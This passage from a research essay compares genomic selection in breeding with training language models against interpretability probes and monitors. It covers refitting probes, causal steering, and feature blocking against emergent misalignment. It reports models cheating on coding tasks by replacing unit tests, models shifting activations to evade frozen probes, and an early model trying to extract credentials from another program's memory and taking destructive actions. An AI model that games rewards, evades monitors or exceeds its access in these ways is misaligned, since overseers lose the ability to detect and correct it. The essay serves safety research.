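With a penalty of 3, honesty therefore has a higher expected reward than cheating only if c − f exceeds the failure rate of honest attempts, which was about 65% when cheating typically broke out. Before training, the deception probe flagged 51% of cheats and 10% of other responses, so c − f was 41 percentage points. Cheating had the higher expected reward from the start, even if the probe never changed. The probe fitted to actual cheats flagged 92% of them and roughly 6% of other responses, a difference of about 86 points, so honesty had the higher expected reward.

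The condition assumes that c stays constant, but evasion lowers it. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor by flipping 30% of the true labels at random, which left no pattern in the errors for the model to exploit. The monitor's c − f was only 0.40, about the same as the deception probe's, yet it suppressed cheating at least as well as the probes and language-model judges they tried. The outcome therefore depends on both the average reward and whether the model can find a type of cheat that the probe consistently misses.

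### Survivals and failures side by side

These cases might differ from the failures in how easy the wanted behaviour was to learn, whether the unwanted behaviour increased the reward, how long training ran, and whether another score limited the reward.

| Case | Wanted behaviour | Reward for the unwanted behaviour | Length | Other limits on the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims (Prasad and colleagues) | Easy: withdraw a flagged claim | Only through probe errors | 360 steps | Checks on readability and detail | Behaviour improved, probes still worked |
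| Toxicity, preference training | Easy: 77% of replies already harmless | Only through probe errors | About 7,000 pairs | Pairs fixed in advance | Behaviour improved, probes still worked |
| Toxicity, probe in the loss | Hard: training text was toxic | Better prediction of that text | 10,000 comments | Prediction loss | Behaviour got worse, AUC stayed high |
| Coding, probe fitted to cheats | Moderate: 20% to 38% solved at first | 3 points if undetected | 200 to 400 steps | Unit tests, which the model could replace | Cheating suppressed, readings shifted on new data |
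| Coding, deception probe | Moderate: 20% solved at first | 3 points if undetected | 400 steps | Unit tests, which the model could replace | Most runs cheated |
| Countdown, probe alone | Hard: 29% or 55% solved at first | As much as a right answer with the same score | 100 steps | None | Accuracy collapsed |

The explanation that best fits the results is that a probe survives when the wanted behaviour is easy. Goodfire's model could earn a good reward by withdrawing claims, nine in ten of which were false, whereas the Countdown model had to get better at arithmetic. Wong and colleagues also tested difficulty on its own by varying how hard their programming problems were. Without a monitor, every run learned to cheat on hard problems, of which the model could solve 20% at the start. Only 60% of runs learned to cheat on easier problems, of which the model could solve 49% at the start, and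 cheating began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed cheating.

Extra reward for bad behaviour makes failure more likely, but failure doesn't seem to require it. In Countdown, only the probe rewarded wrong answers, and training still ruined the model. Extra reward doesn't always lead to failure either. Cheating at code earned 3 points, but a probe fitted to that kind of cheat was enough to prevent it.

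The number of steps is a poor measure of how much pressure training put on a probe, because that pressure can differ greatly between runs. Goodfire penalised movement away from the reference model with a coefficient of 0.02, compared with 0.001 in Countdown. If both penalties count a whole response in the same way, β is 50 for Goodfire and 1,000 for Countdown. At the optimum, a probe score that is 0.01 higher then makes a response 1.6 times as likely for Goodfire, compared with 22,000 times for Countdown. Goodfire replaced its reference model once during training, which could double its β to 100, still a tenth of Countdown's. Its 360 steps may therefore have put less pressure on the probes than Countdown's 100 steps. Goodfire's corrections were also still improving at step 360, so nobody knows when, or whether, its reward would have stopped working.

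Goodfire's other limits blocked some obvious ways to exploit the reward probes. An unreadable response received a reward of −0.2, and a response that was vague or referred to the grading received zero. Goodfire also capped probe scores at 0.95, so higher scores brought no extra reward. But none of these limits tested whether a correction was true, so a fluent, specific and false correction could still have received nearly the full reward if the probe scored it highly. In Countdown, multiplying by the checker's result prevented that kind of error from being rewarded.

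Giving the monitor a large influence on the reward can itself cause problems. In coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, stronger penalties reduced cheating but also tended to shift the probe's readings more. One penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of the runs with this penalty, the model stopped solving the coding problems and wrote useless responses that scored well on the probe, such as a single line of code that prints "Hello, world!".

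The cases also differ in which activations the probes read. Goodfire scored responses on a frozen copy of the model, and Wehner and Fritz scored theirs on the original model before preference training began. In Countdown and the later coding experiments, the probes read activations from the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and their rules for readable text with making good corrections easier to learn than evasion. They may be right, but they did not train a second model with the probes reading its own activations, so the easy task and the weaker pressure could explain the result equally well.

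## Does it help to select on causes instead of correlates?

Probes and DNA markers both rely on correlation, and geneticists have long hoped to select on the causal loci instead. Doing so helps in breeding, but less than one might expect. Causes are much easier to test for in a model, but training can change them.

### What a causal locus can still lose

Recombination can separate a marker from a causal locus. If the breeder reads the causal locus directly, there is no separate marker to lose, so the recombination rate c is zero and the fraction of linkage disequilibrium D left after t generations, (1 − c)^t, stays at 1.

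The locus can still stop being useful once the favourable variant is fixed, although by then the breeder has got what they wanted from it. It is worse if the variant's effect changes because the genes it interacts with have become more or less common. *The big challenge for livestock genomics is to make sequence data pay* (Johnsson, 2023) gives this as one reason why predictions work less well on genetically distant animals.

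Suppose variant B adds 10 kg of milk in cows that carry variant C at another locus and subtracts 5 kg in cows that don't. If 80% of the herd carries C, B adds 7 kg on average. If C drops to 20%, B subtracts 2 kg on average, and a breeder still using the old estimate would select in the wrong direction. A change of environment can also change B's average effect. If B helps only cows on rich feed, for example, its average effect depends on how many farms provide rich feed.

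### Causal variants in a simulated herd

In *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction*, Yang, Calus and colleagues (2025) simulated livestock in which they knew every causal variant. The trait had a heritability of 0.25, and at the start about 8,170 causal loci and 55,000 markers varied. They used a reference population of 12,500 animals from generations 11 to 15 to predict the breeding values of 500 animals in generation 16. They repeated the simulation 20 times.

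With markers alone, genomic BLUP had an accuracy of 0.76. Adding all the causal variants raised this by less than 0.01. The model gave each causal variant no more weight than any of the 55,000 markers. A second model treated the causal variants and the markers as separate groups, so that the causal variants could account for a larger share of the variance. Its accuracy peaked at about 0.83 when the included causal variants explained 80% of the genetic variance. Including all of them lowered accuracy to 0.80, because the thousands of variants with tiny effects got the same weight as the important ones. Weighting each variant by the variance it truly explained prevented this drop.

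Yang and colleagues also used data from generations 11 to 15 to predict generations 16 to 20. When the included variants explained 80% of the genetic variance, accuracy declined more slowly in the two-part model than in ordinary genomic BLUP. The other methods, including two from machine learning, did not gain this advantage from the same variants. When the included variants (only eight or nine) explained 5% of the variance, accuracy declined at a similar rate in every model.

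Knowing the causal variants kept predictions accurate for longer, provided the breeder knew most of them and used a model that distinguished them from other variants. But the simulated breeder chose parents using pedigree predictions, not the causal variants. Selecting on the causal variants would bring those with the largest effects to fixation sooner, so the advantage might not last as long. The simulation also had no gene interactions, so a variant's effect could not change as it did in the example with B and C.

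### Why the causes are hard to find

Real breeders are far below 80%. *Evidence for and localization of proposed causative variants* estimates that researchers have isolated probably fewer than 50 putative causal variants for traits relevant to livestock breeding. Small effects and long-range linkage disequilibrium (LD) make the search hard, and researchers have no standard set of experiments for finding the causal variant in an associated region.

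LD makes it hard to tell a causal variant from its neighbours. Suppose a causal variant explains 0.1% of the variance in a trait, and a neighbouring marker has a correlation of 0.95 with it. By a rough calculation, the neighbour will show the stronger association in about 31% of studies of 10,000 animals. With many such neighbours, one of them will often show the strongest association. *Integrative analysis of GWAS, Bayesian fine-mapping, Mendelian randomization and colocalization* notes that in dairy cattle the top marker in a region is often not the causal one.

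Sequencing the whole genome has helped less than expected. The sequence should include the causal variants, but *Genome-wide fine-mapping identifies pleiotropic and functional variants that predict many traits* explains that they are still difficult to identify, for the same reasons. Johnsson reviews several studies in which millions of sequenced variants predicted breeding values little or no better than a standard chip with about 50,000 markers. Adding promising variants from the sequence to the chip worked better, and in one dairy study it raised reliability by an average of 2.7 percentage points. In a simulation he cites, including every causal variant brought only a modest gain, and a large gain also required knowing the size of each variant's effect.

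Breeders have also had little immediate need to identify causal variants. Johnsson notes that estimated breeding values can be just as accurate when a causal variant's effect is assigned to a neighbouring variant in strong LD with it. Accuracy falls only once recombination has separated the two variants, and breeders who keep collecting trait records can re-estimate the effects before then.

### Testing for causes in a model

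A developer can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the same prompt again, which a breeder can't easily do with a cow. In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations as it runs:

h ← h + α·d

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, d is the direction and α sets the strength. The weights stay the same. If the model uses d to produce a behaviour, adding d should change that behaviour more than adding a random direction of the same length. This control is necessary because any large enough change to h disrupts the model. A stricter test requires that adding d causes the behaviour in a model that lacks it and that subtracting d removes the behaviour from a model that has it.

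Yeung and Ramaswamy steered with their Countdown probe by adding its direction at the end of the model's reasoning. They then let the model finish and counted correct answers on 97 puzzles. They did this for the model they had fitted the probe on and for run A's model, which they had trained on the probe's score alone.

| Strength α | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
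|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before the model was trained on the probe, steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering along a random one. This isn't very surprising, because by the end of its reasoning the model has usually either found an equation or failed to, and pushing its activations towards "correct" doesn't supply the missing arithmetic. The probe's direction could track very accurately how the reasoning went without influencing what the model does next.

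After training, steering along the probe direction at a strength of 1 gave accuracy 8 points higher than steering along the random direction, and Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the probe direction partly causal. The evidence for this is weak. With 97 puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. The percentages after training fit 194 answers better than 97, so there may have been two answers per puzzle, which could reduce the standard error to about 4 points. The 8-point difference is also the largest of three, and at a strength of 2 the probe direction did 5 points worse than the random one. Most of the 8-point gap comes from the random direction lowering accuracy, since the probe direction raised it by only 1.6 points compared with no steering.

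They also steered run A's model along another direction that predicts correctness but wasn't rewarded in training, and found no effect. They take this as evidence that training had changed the rewarded direction specifically. But without steering, the same model got 27.8% right in that test and 23.7% in the other, so results could differ by 4 points for reasons unrelated to steering.

### Features that work the other way

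Even when a feature does affect behaviour, it may not do so in the way its name suggests. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic released only to selected partners, became even more aggressive when Anthropic blocked its features for "security risk" and "unsafe code". The blog says the model had been using those features to recognise what it shouldn't do. It cites a section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, but that section reports something different.

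Anthropic found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number measures how active one feature is, and researchers name the feature by looking at the texts where its number is high. In one session, an early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the attempt.

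Amplifying this feature made the model search for credentials less, often because it stopped and refused the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but then the model never considered looking in memory and continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, amplifying such a feature moderately made the bad action more common, and amplifying it further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and its wrongness, so weak amplification makes the model think of the action and strong amplification makes it refuse.

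A probe built on this feature would have correctly flagged the bad behaviour, since the feature was active during it. But a developer can't tell from this correlation what will happen if training pushes the feature down. Training might remove the idea of the bad action or the caution that would have stopped it.

Anthropic got a more clearly surprising result with emotion vectors, which are directions it derived from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Its researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia did the opposite. A developer who assumed that calm models are safe, and trained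 the model to score high on "peaceful", might well have made it more destructive.

In this case the correlation would have given the right answer, because in sessions without steering, positive emotions were higher before destructive actions than before harmless ones. Trusting the label would have caused the mistake. Anthropic had similarly found in earlier work that features that seemed to concern gender bias could also have a large effect on age bias.

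A steering result may also become outdated as training continues. The system card reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature's effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use it, and training changes those layers too. In breeding, the effect of a causal locus also depends on other genes, but one generation of selection usually changes the frequencies of their variants only slightly.

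### Blocking causes during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come closest to directly comparing causes and correlates in training. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They wanted the model to learn the bad financial advice without behaving badly elsewhere.

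They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after this fine-tuning and listed the sparse autoencoder features that had changed most. Next they steered with each one, to see whether it could bring on misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They kept the 20 that did this best without making the answers incoherent. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss was

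task loss + λ · Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the level of feature k in the model being trained, zₖ⁰ is its level in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Features that fall with misalignment had the reverse penalty.

The penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data, although all 20 features came from the financial data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model gave the intended bad advice about 4% less often. Choosing features by their causal effect mattered. Penalising random features, or the features that had changed most whether or not they passed the steering test, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

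However, misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, even under a strong penalty. They had applied the penalty at layer 20 of 32. Misalignment returned even when they froze the later layers, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's as the model wrote its answer, so its cause was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could also produce misalignment. The most likely explanation is that training had produced misalignment in a way the penalty didn't cover. If the penalty held the original 20 features near their starting levels, as it was meant to, a developer monitoring them would have seen nothing wrong.

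Similarly, if a breeder holds one causal locus constant but keeps selecting for the trait, the trait will change through other loci.

### Removing or supplying a direction

Other methods change the activations themselves during fine-tuning instead of penalising a reading. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes out the part of the activations that lies along an unwanted direction d (of length 1):

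h ← h − (h · d)d

The model then can't use that direction, at least at that layer, to fit the training data. The reading there is always zero, so training puts no pressure on it. But if the data favour the unwanted behaviour, training can still produce it through other directions, as seems to have happened in the blocking experiment.

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It uses persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it that trait, then removes the vector after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it. In a simplified picture, if the data call for a trait level of T and the vector supplies c, training adds only T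 − c, which is the level that remains once the vector is removed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models. Without steering, fine-tuning on data that showed each trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait expression that remained at the strongest steering they tried. Its last column gives the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the models trained on hallucination data answered harmfully.

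| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful answers, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so the method did little damage to the models' abilities, but it nearly always left most of the trait in place. The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination, and most of that change came at strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. This side effect was mostly welcome, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have already weakened refusals. But on Llama, steering against sycophancy raised the share of harmful answers from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

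In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, blocking features reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did for the same loss of task performance. But preventative steering may damage the signal less. Under a penalty, the training data still push the model towards the bad behaviour, so training continues to favour other ways of producing it. If the added vector supplies that behaviour during training, there is less pressure to move the trait to a different direction, and the persona vector should still detect it.

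That prediction still needs a test. Trait scores measure how the model behaves, but they don't measure whether the vector still tracks that behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to map the traits of two models, and leaves to future research whether such a map still holds after fine-tuning. A researcher could test the prediction by running the fine-tuned model without the added vector and measuring how well the original persona vector ranks its hallucinated answers above its accurate ones.

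## Does re-estimating the signal restore it?

Breeders can restore much of a prediction's lost accuracy by measuring the trait again in recent animals and re-estimating the marker effects, as they did in the laying hens. A developer can likewise fit a new probe to a trained model. Researchers disagree about whether to keep refitting the probe while the model trains on it.

### How breeders update a prediction

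To update a prediction, the breeder measures the trait in some of the latest candidates, adds their records and DNA to the reference population, and runs the regression again. Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, simulated 15 yearly cycles of this process in barley, starting from the DNA of 764 real breeding lines. In each cycle the simulated breeder predicted the merit of 1,000 candidates, used the best 100 as parents, and grew 150 in field trials, whose results went into the next cycle's predictions. For comparison, another simulated breeder never updated the reference population.

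Skipping the updates made little difference at first. By the fifth cycle, the predictions without new data were clearly less accurate, and around the eighth the trait stopped improving because selection was acting mostly on noise. Updating prevented this decline whichever 150 candidates the breeder measured. In early cycles, measuring the highest-ranked candidates worked slightly better than measuring random ones, and measuring the lowest-ranked worked slightly worse, but by the tenth cycle the differences in accuracy were negligible. Breeders can therefore update the predictions using field data from their best candidates, which they want to test anyway.

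How often to re-estimate the signal depends on how fast its accuracy falls and how much new measurements cost. Melchinger and Frisch re-estimated after every four rounds of selection because they wanted accuracy to stay above a quarter of its starting level. The losses they report imply that about 31% of the starting accuracy remains after four rounds.

Old records sometimes add little to accuracy, or even reduce it. When Neyhart and colleagues kept only the most recent 764 lines, accuracy by the fifteenth cycle was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than when they kept all 2,864, because the old lines carried associations that recombination had since broken. Melchinger and Frisch gained almost nothing by adding the previous cycle's records, which were four rounds of selection out of date. *A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations* compared predictions for the youngest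 pigs based on only the previous generation's records with predictions based on all earlier records. The two were about equally accurate for four of five traits in Landrace, but for only two of five in Yorkshire.

Other results favour keeping old data. Sant'Anna, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Multigenerational prediction of genetic values using genome-enabled prediction*, simulated four generations of random mating without selection. For a trait with a heritability of 0.3, the average reliability was 0.20 when they estimated marker effects in the base generation alone, 0.42 with a single later generation and 0.63 with combined generations. The combined sets were also larger, which probably explains part of the gain. *Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation* cites a study in which the best number of cycles was 10 for a trait with 40 causal loci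 and 30 for one with 4,289. Small effects take more data to estimate, so old records can be useful even if they are partly out of date.

### What updating cannot recover

Accuracy kept falling in the barley simulation even with an update every cycle. Neyhart and colleagues compared the correlations between markers and causal loci in the reference population with those among the candidates. When they kept only recent lines in the reference population, the two matched better after the fifth cycle, so outdated associations did not explain the decline. The population was running out of genetic variance while the noise in the field trials stayed the same. Heritability started at 0.5 and would drop to 0.17 if four-fifths of the genetic variance disappeared. Each new record would then carry much less information about a plant's genes.

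About 10% of the causal loci were fixed after one cycle and about 70% after fifteen. Better estimates of a variant's effect don't help once the unfavourable variant is fixed. Neyhart and colleagues infer that the breeder who never updated the estimates fixed more unfavourable variants, because that breeder's population had a similar number of fixed loci but made less progress.

Updating also can't bring back variants that the population lost because no marker tracked them, as in Jannink's barley. *Optimizing Genomic Selection for a Sorghum Breeding Program in Haiti* gives such losses as one reason genomic selection uses up variance faster than selection on the measured trait. Melchinger and Frisch therefore recommend a large reference population and accurate measurements from the start, because spending more later cannot make up for favourable variants already lost. *Optimizing self-pollinated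 crop breeding employing genomic selection* reports that accuracy tended to fall to very low levels after 10 to 12 cycles despite updating, and suggests bringing in parents from outside the population.

### Fitting a new probe to the trained model

The equivalent for a model is to sample new outputs after training, label them by a method that played no part in the training, and fit a new probe to the trained model's activations on them. This may be necessary even if nobody trained the model on the old probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model was trained with rewards for its code, and a probe fitted beforehand lost more accuracy during the training than probes refitted at each step. Breeders see a similar decline in accuracy under random mating.

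A developer can decide when to refit by checking the old probe on current outputs. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measures how stale a frozen reading has become by its rank correlation with a separate panel's scores on samples from the current model. The correlation decays. This measure is close to what breeders call accuracy and has the same weakness, since the correlation can also fall because the samples have become more alike.

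New probes fitted after training often work. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* reports an AUC of at least 0.93 for new probes after the model was trained on probes, though the results come from single runs. The old probes still worked there too, so a case in which the old probe failed is more informative about whether re-estimating restores the signal.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen started with two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign texts. At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote answers, and a gradient through the probe pushed the activations behind those answers towards the benign side. A separate penalty limited how much the model changed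 on ordinary requests.

They compared three ways of handling the probe. In the first, they froze the probe's weights and had it read the activations of the model being trained (Goodfire instead froze the model that the probe read). In the second, they updated the probe after every step, starting from its current weights. In the third, they fitted a new probe from scratch after every step. They also repeated the comparison with a set of 16 non-linear probes in place of the single linear one.

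With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) never dropped below 0.40. Updating the probes reduced harmfulness substantially. The table shows how well new linear probes, fitted after training, still distinguished harmful from benign texts at the best layer.

| Probe used in training | Handling | AUC of new probe, Mistral 7B | AUC of new probe, Llama 3 8B |
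|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Fitted anew | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Fitted anew | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The frozen runs show that a successful refit is not evidence that the old probe was trustworthy during training. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and benign answers in the same direction, until both lay on the benign side of the old threshold, so the frozen probe rewarded harmful answers as if they were benign. The gap between the two groups remained, and a new probe could still separate them linearly, with an AUC of 0.90 on Llama. A developer who looked only at that final AUC would not know that the training had failed.

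The refits also leave some doubt about whether a new probe would catch the trained model misbehaving. The researchers refit the probes on new activations, but used texts from the same labelled dataset as before. The AUCs therefore show that the trained model still represents harmfulness when it reads other people's text, but not how well a probe would detect the harmful answers it still writes.

One example suggests that these can differ. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, a trained Llama wrote a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. It could equally mean that the probe partly detects dangerous topics, whether or not the answer is harmful.

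Fresh labels are also hard to collect once training has made bad outputs rare, as it did in the coding experiments. If 1% of outputs are dishonest, a developer who labels 500 will find about five, too few to measure an AUC well. *ActProbe* (2026) deals with a similar shortage in robot training. It refits a failure detector at every step on recent episodes and adds a fixed set of 200 older ones so that it always has enough failures to learn from. But the older failures may not resemble the new ones.

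A developer can also choose which outputs to label. Breeders do well by measuring the candidates that score highest, because these become the next parents. Training likewise makes the outputs that score best on a probe more common, so labelling those outputs should reveal early whether the probe has started to reward the wrong thing. In the Countdown experiment, the probe and the checker disagreed so much by step 60 that a few dozen labels would have been enough to reveal the problem.

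### Should the probe be refreshed during training?

Neel Nanda, who also worked on the coding experiments with Wong and Engels, worries more about refreshed probes than frozen ones. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), he argues that retraining a probe every 100 steps, for example, seems likely to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all, which could also break other interpretability techniques. He thinks a developer can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, but says he does not know whether it would work. He concedes that refreshing the probe would probably make the training more effective.

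His concern makes sense geometrically. A model can evade a frozen linear probe by shifting all its activations in one direction, with little loss of performance and no change to the distinction between harmful and benign. If the developer refits the probe, its threshold moves with the activations and the shift no longer helps. The model can then lower its penalty by no longer producing the behaviour, or by making harmful answers resemble benign ones along every direction a linear probe could use, which would leave later linear probes nothing to detect.

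One commenter on the essay objects that a model that has moved its representation once will probably move it again, but if a new linear probe could read the representation after the first move, a new one probably can after the next. On this view, the risk of an unreadable representation is about the same as it was at the start, so a developer who accepted that risk once has no reason to refuse it now. Nanda appears to have replied that refreshing the probe and continuing to train will eventually break it, because this puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

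The two positions are compatible. Suppose the commenter is right that past shifts make no difference, and each refresh followed by more training has a 1% chance of making the behaviour unreadable. The chance that the behaviour is still readable after 100 refreshes is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The pressure from a frozen probe largely stops once the probe no longer detects the behaviour, but a refreshed probe keeps applying pressure until the behaviour changes or no probe can read it. So the risk depends on how quickly training removes the behaviour, and on whether the behaviour can become unreadable without harming the model's own reasoning, which *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* treats as the main question.

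The Zurich and Tübingen results are evidence against Nanda's fear, at least over a short run. Harmfulness was about as readable after training against a probe refreshed fifty times as after training against a frozen one. Training against the 16 non-linear probes reduced the new probe's AUC by 0.02 to 0.04, but nearly all of that reduction also occurred when the 16 probes were frozen. Training Qwen3-14B for 30 steps against updated probes raised its share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. New probes still had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on texts like those used to fit them. On the test of honesty under pressure, their AUC was only about 0.7, roughly the same as that of a probe on the original model.

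A small piece of evidence favours Nanda's view. Some of the later layers became harder to read, but only when the researchers refitted the probe after every step. The table does not show this because it reports only the best layer.

The experiment was also an easy test for refreshed probes, because the training did not reward harmful answers and so put little pressure on the model to preserve them. The improvement also came partly from the models breaking down. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and a large share of their answers, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text such as endless repetition. Training that required a model to stay both coherent and harmful might have pushed it more strongly toward a representation that probes could not read.

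### What the breeding record supports

The breeding evidence initially seems to support the commenter. The simulated barley breeder refreshed the signal inside the loop by re-estimating the marker effects in every cycle and selecting on the new estimates. After 15 cycles, the markers still tracked the causal loci that varied, and when only recent data were used, they tracked them more consistently than before.

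The success of repeated updates in breeding is no evidence that refreshed probes are safe. Nanda's worry is that training changes the activations in whatever way defeats the current probe, and breeding has no such process. Selection can fix a marker, but it can't rearrange the chromosome so that the next regression finds nothing, and updating a marker's estimated effect does not speed up recombination.

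The breeding evidence better supports collecting fresh labels than refitting a probe on old ones. Breeders restore accuracy by measuring the trait again in current candidates, which shows where the old estimates have gone wrong. The Zurich and Tübingen experiment refreshed its probes with new activations from the same labelled texts, so it added no comparable measurements. The equivalent in breeding would be rereading the old animals' DNA, which would change nothing. If a model learns a kind of dishonesty that is missing from the original texts, refitting on those texts may never teach the probe to detect it.

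Refitting the robot detector is closer to what breeders do, because each refit includes newly labelled episodes. But it doesn't test Nanda's claim either, because the robot was rewarded for completing the task, and misleading the detector would not have increased its reward.

An even closer match would be to refit the probe with fresh labels but run it on a frozen copy of the original model. The new labels would correct the probe as the model's writing changed, while the activations for any given text stayed the same. Goodfire used a frozen copy but did not refit its reward probes during the run.

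### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers would need a task in which bad behaviour pays, such as the coding problems where an undetected cheat earned as much as a correct solution. They could train the same model for several thousand steps with the probe score in the reward, and vary only how they treat the probe:

| Probe during training | Labels for refitting | Activations it reads |
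|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Frozen | – | Model in training |
| Refreshed | Original texts | Model in training |
| Refreshed | Current outputs | Model in training |
| Refreshed | Current outputs | Frozen copy |

The runs with refreshed probes should use different numbers of refreshes, say 1, 10 or 100, over the same number of training steps. Otherwise it would be hard to separate the effect of refreshing from the effect of longer training. Each version would need several runs. Another set of runs, with a gradient through the probe, would show whether that gradient makes the damage worse.

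After training, the researchers would fit new linear and non-linear probes at every layer of each model. They would test these probes on newly labelled outputs and on a fixed set of texts that includes cheats. The fixed set is needed because some models may cheat too rarely to supply enough examples. It would also help the researchers avoid mistaking a narrower range of outputs for a loss of readability.

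If Nanda is right, the new probes will do worse the more often the researchers refreshed the old one, and worse than after training with a frozen probe. If the commenter is right about the practical risk, the behaviour will be nearly as readable after 100 refreshes as after one. The last row of the table would help explain any damage. If readability falls when the refreshed probe reads the model in training but not when it reads a frozen copy, the damage comes from pressure on the activations, and developers could keep updating the labels without causing it.

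## What should be kept out of the training target?

Re-estimating a signal can keep it accurate for the trait it tracks, but selection also changes traits outside the target. These changes can seriously harm a breeding program even when every marker works as intended. Training can also change untargeted traits in a model, which is especially harmful if it changes a reading the developer was keeping as a check.

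### Correlated responses

Geneticists call a change in an unselected trait a correlated response. If a breeder selects on measurements of trait X, the average of another trait Y changes in the next generation by

CR_Y = i · h_X · r_g · σ_A(Y)

Here i is the selection intensity, h_X is the accuracy of selecting on a measurement of X (the square root of X's heritability), and σ_A(Y) is the genetic standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation r_g is the correlation between breeding values for the two traits. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give two causes of this correlation. One gene may affect both traits (pleiotropy), or separate genes may lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together (linkage). Recombination gradually removes the part due to linkage but not the part due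 to pleiotropy.

Suppose a dairy breeder keeps the top 10% of candidates by milk yield, which has a heritability of 0.3 and a genetic standard deviation of 500 kg. Yield rises by about 480 kg in the next generation. If the time from calving to the next conception has a genetic standard deviation of 12 days and a genetic correlation of 0.4 with yield, the same selection lengthens it by 1.755 × 0.55 × 0.4 × 12 = 4.6 days. Rauw and colleagues list estimates of this correlation between 0.15 and 0.68.

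Intensity and accuracy affect both changes equally, so in this example the loss of fertility is always 9.6 days per 1,000 kg of milk. Selecting more accurately for milk gets the herd to a given yield sooner, with the same loss of fertility.

The breeder could easily miss the problem in the herd's records. The correlation between two measured traits is

r_p = h_X h_Y r_g + e_X e_Y r_e

where e is √(1 − h²) for each trait and r_e is the correlation between the environmental influences on them. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the share of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. If days to conception has the same heritability, the genetic part of r_p is only 0.04. If well-run farms get both more milk and quicker conception, r_e might be −0.1, which contributes −0.08. High-yielding cows would then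 conceive slightly sooner than others, even though selecting them makes the next generation slower to conceive.

### Forty years of selection for milk

Annual yield per cow in US Holsteins rose by 5,015 kg between 1964 and 2004. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that cows came to need about 30 more days to conceive over the same period. The example above would predict 48 more days, or 30 if the genetic correlation were 0.25 instead of 0.4. Fertility did not change in the unselected Minnesota line, so selection probably caused the decline.

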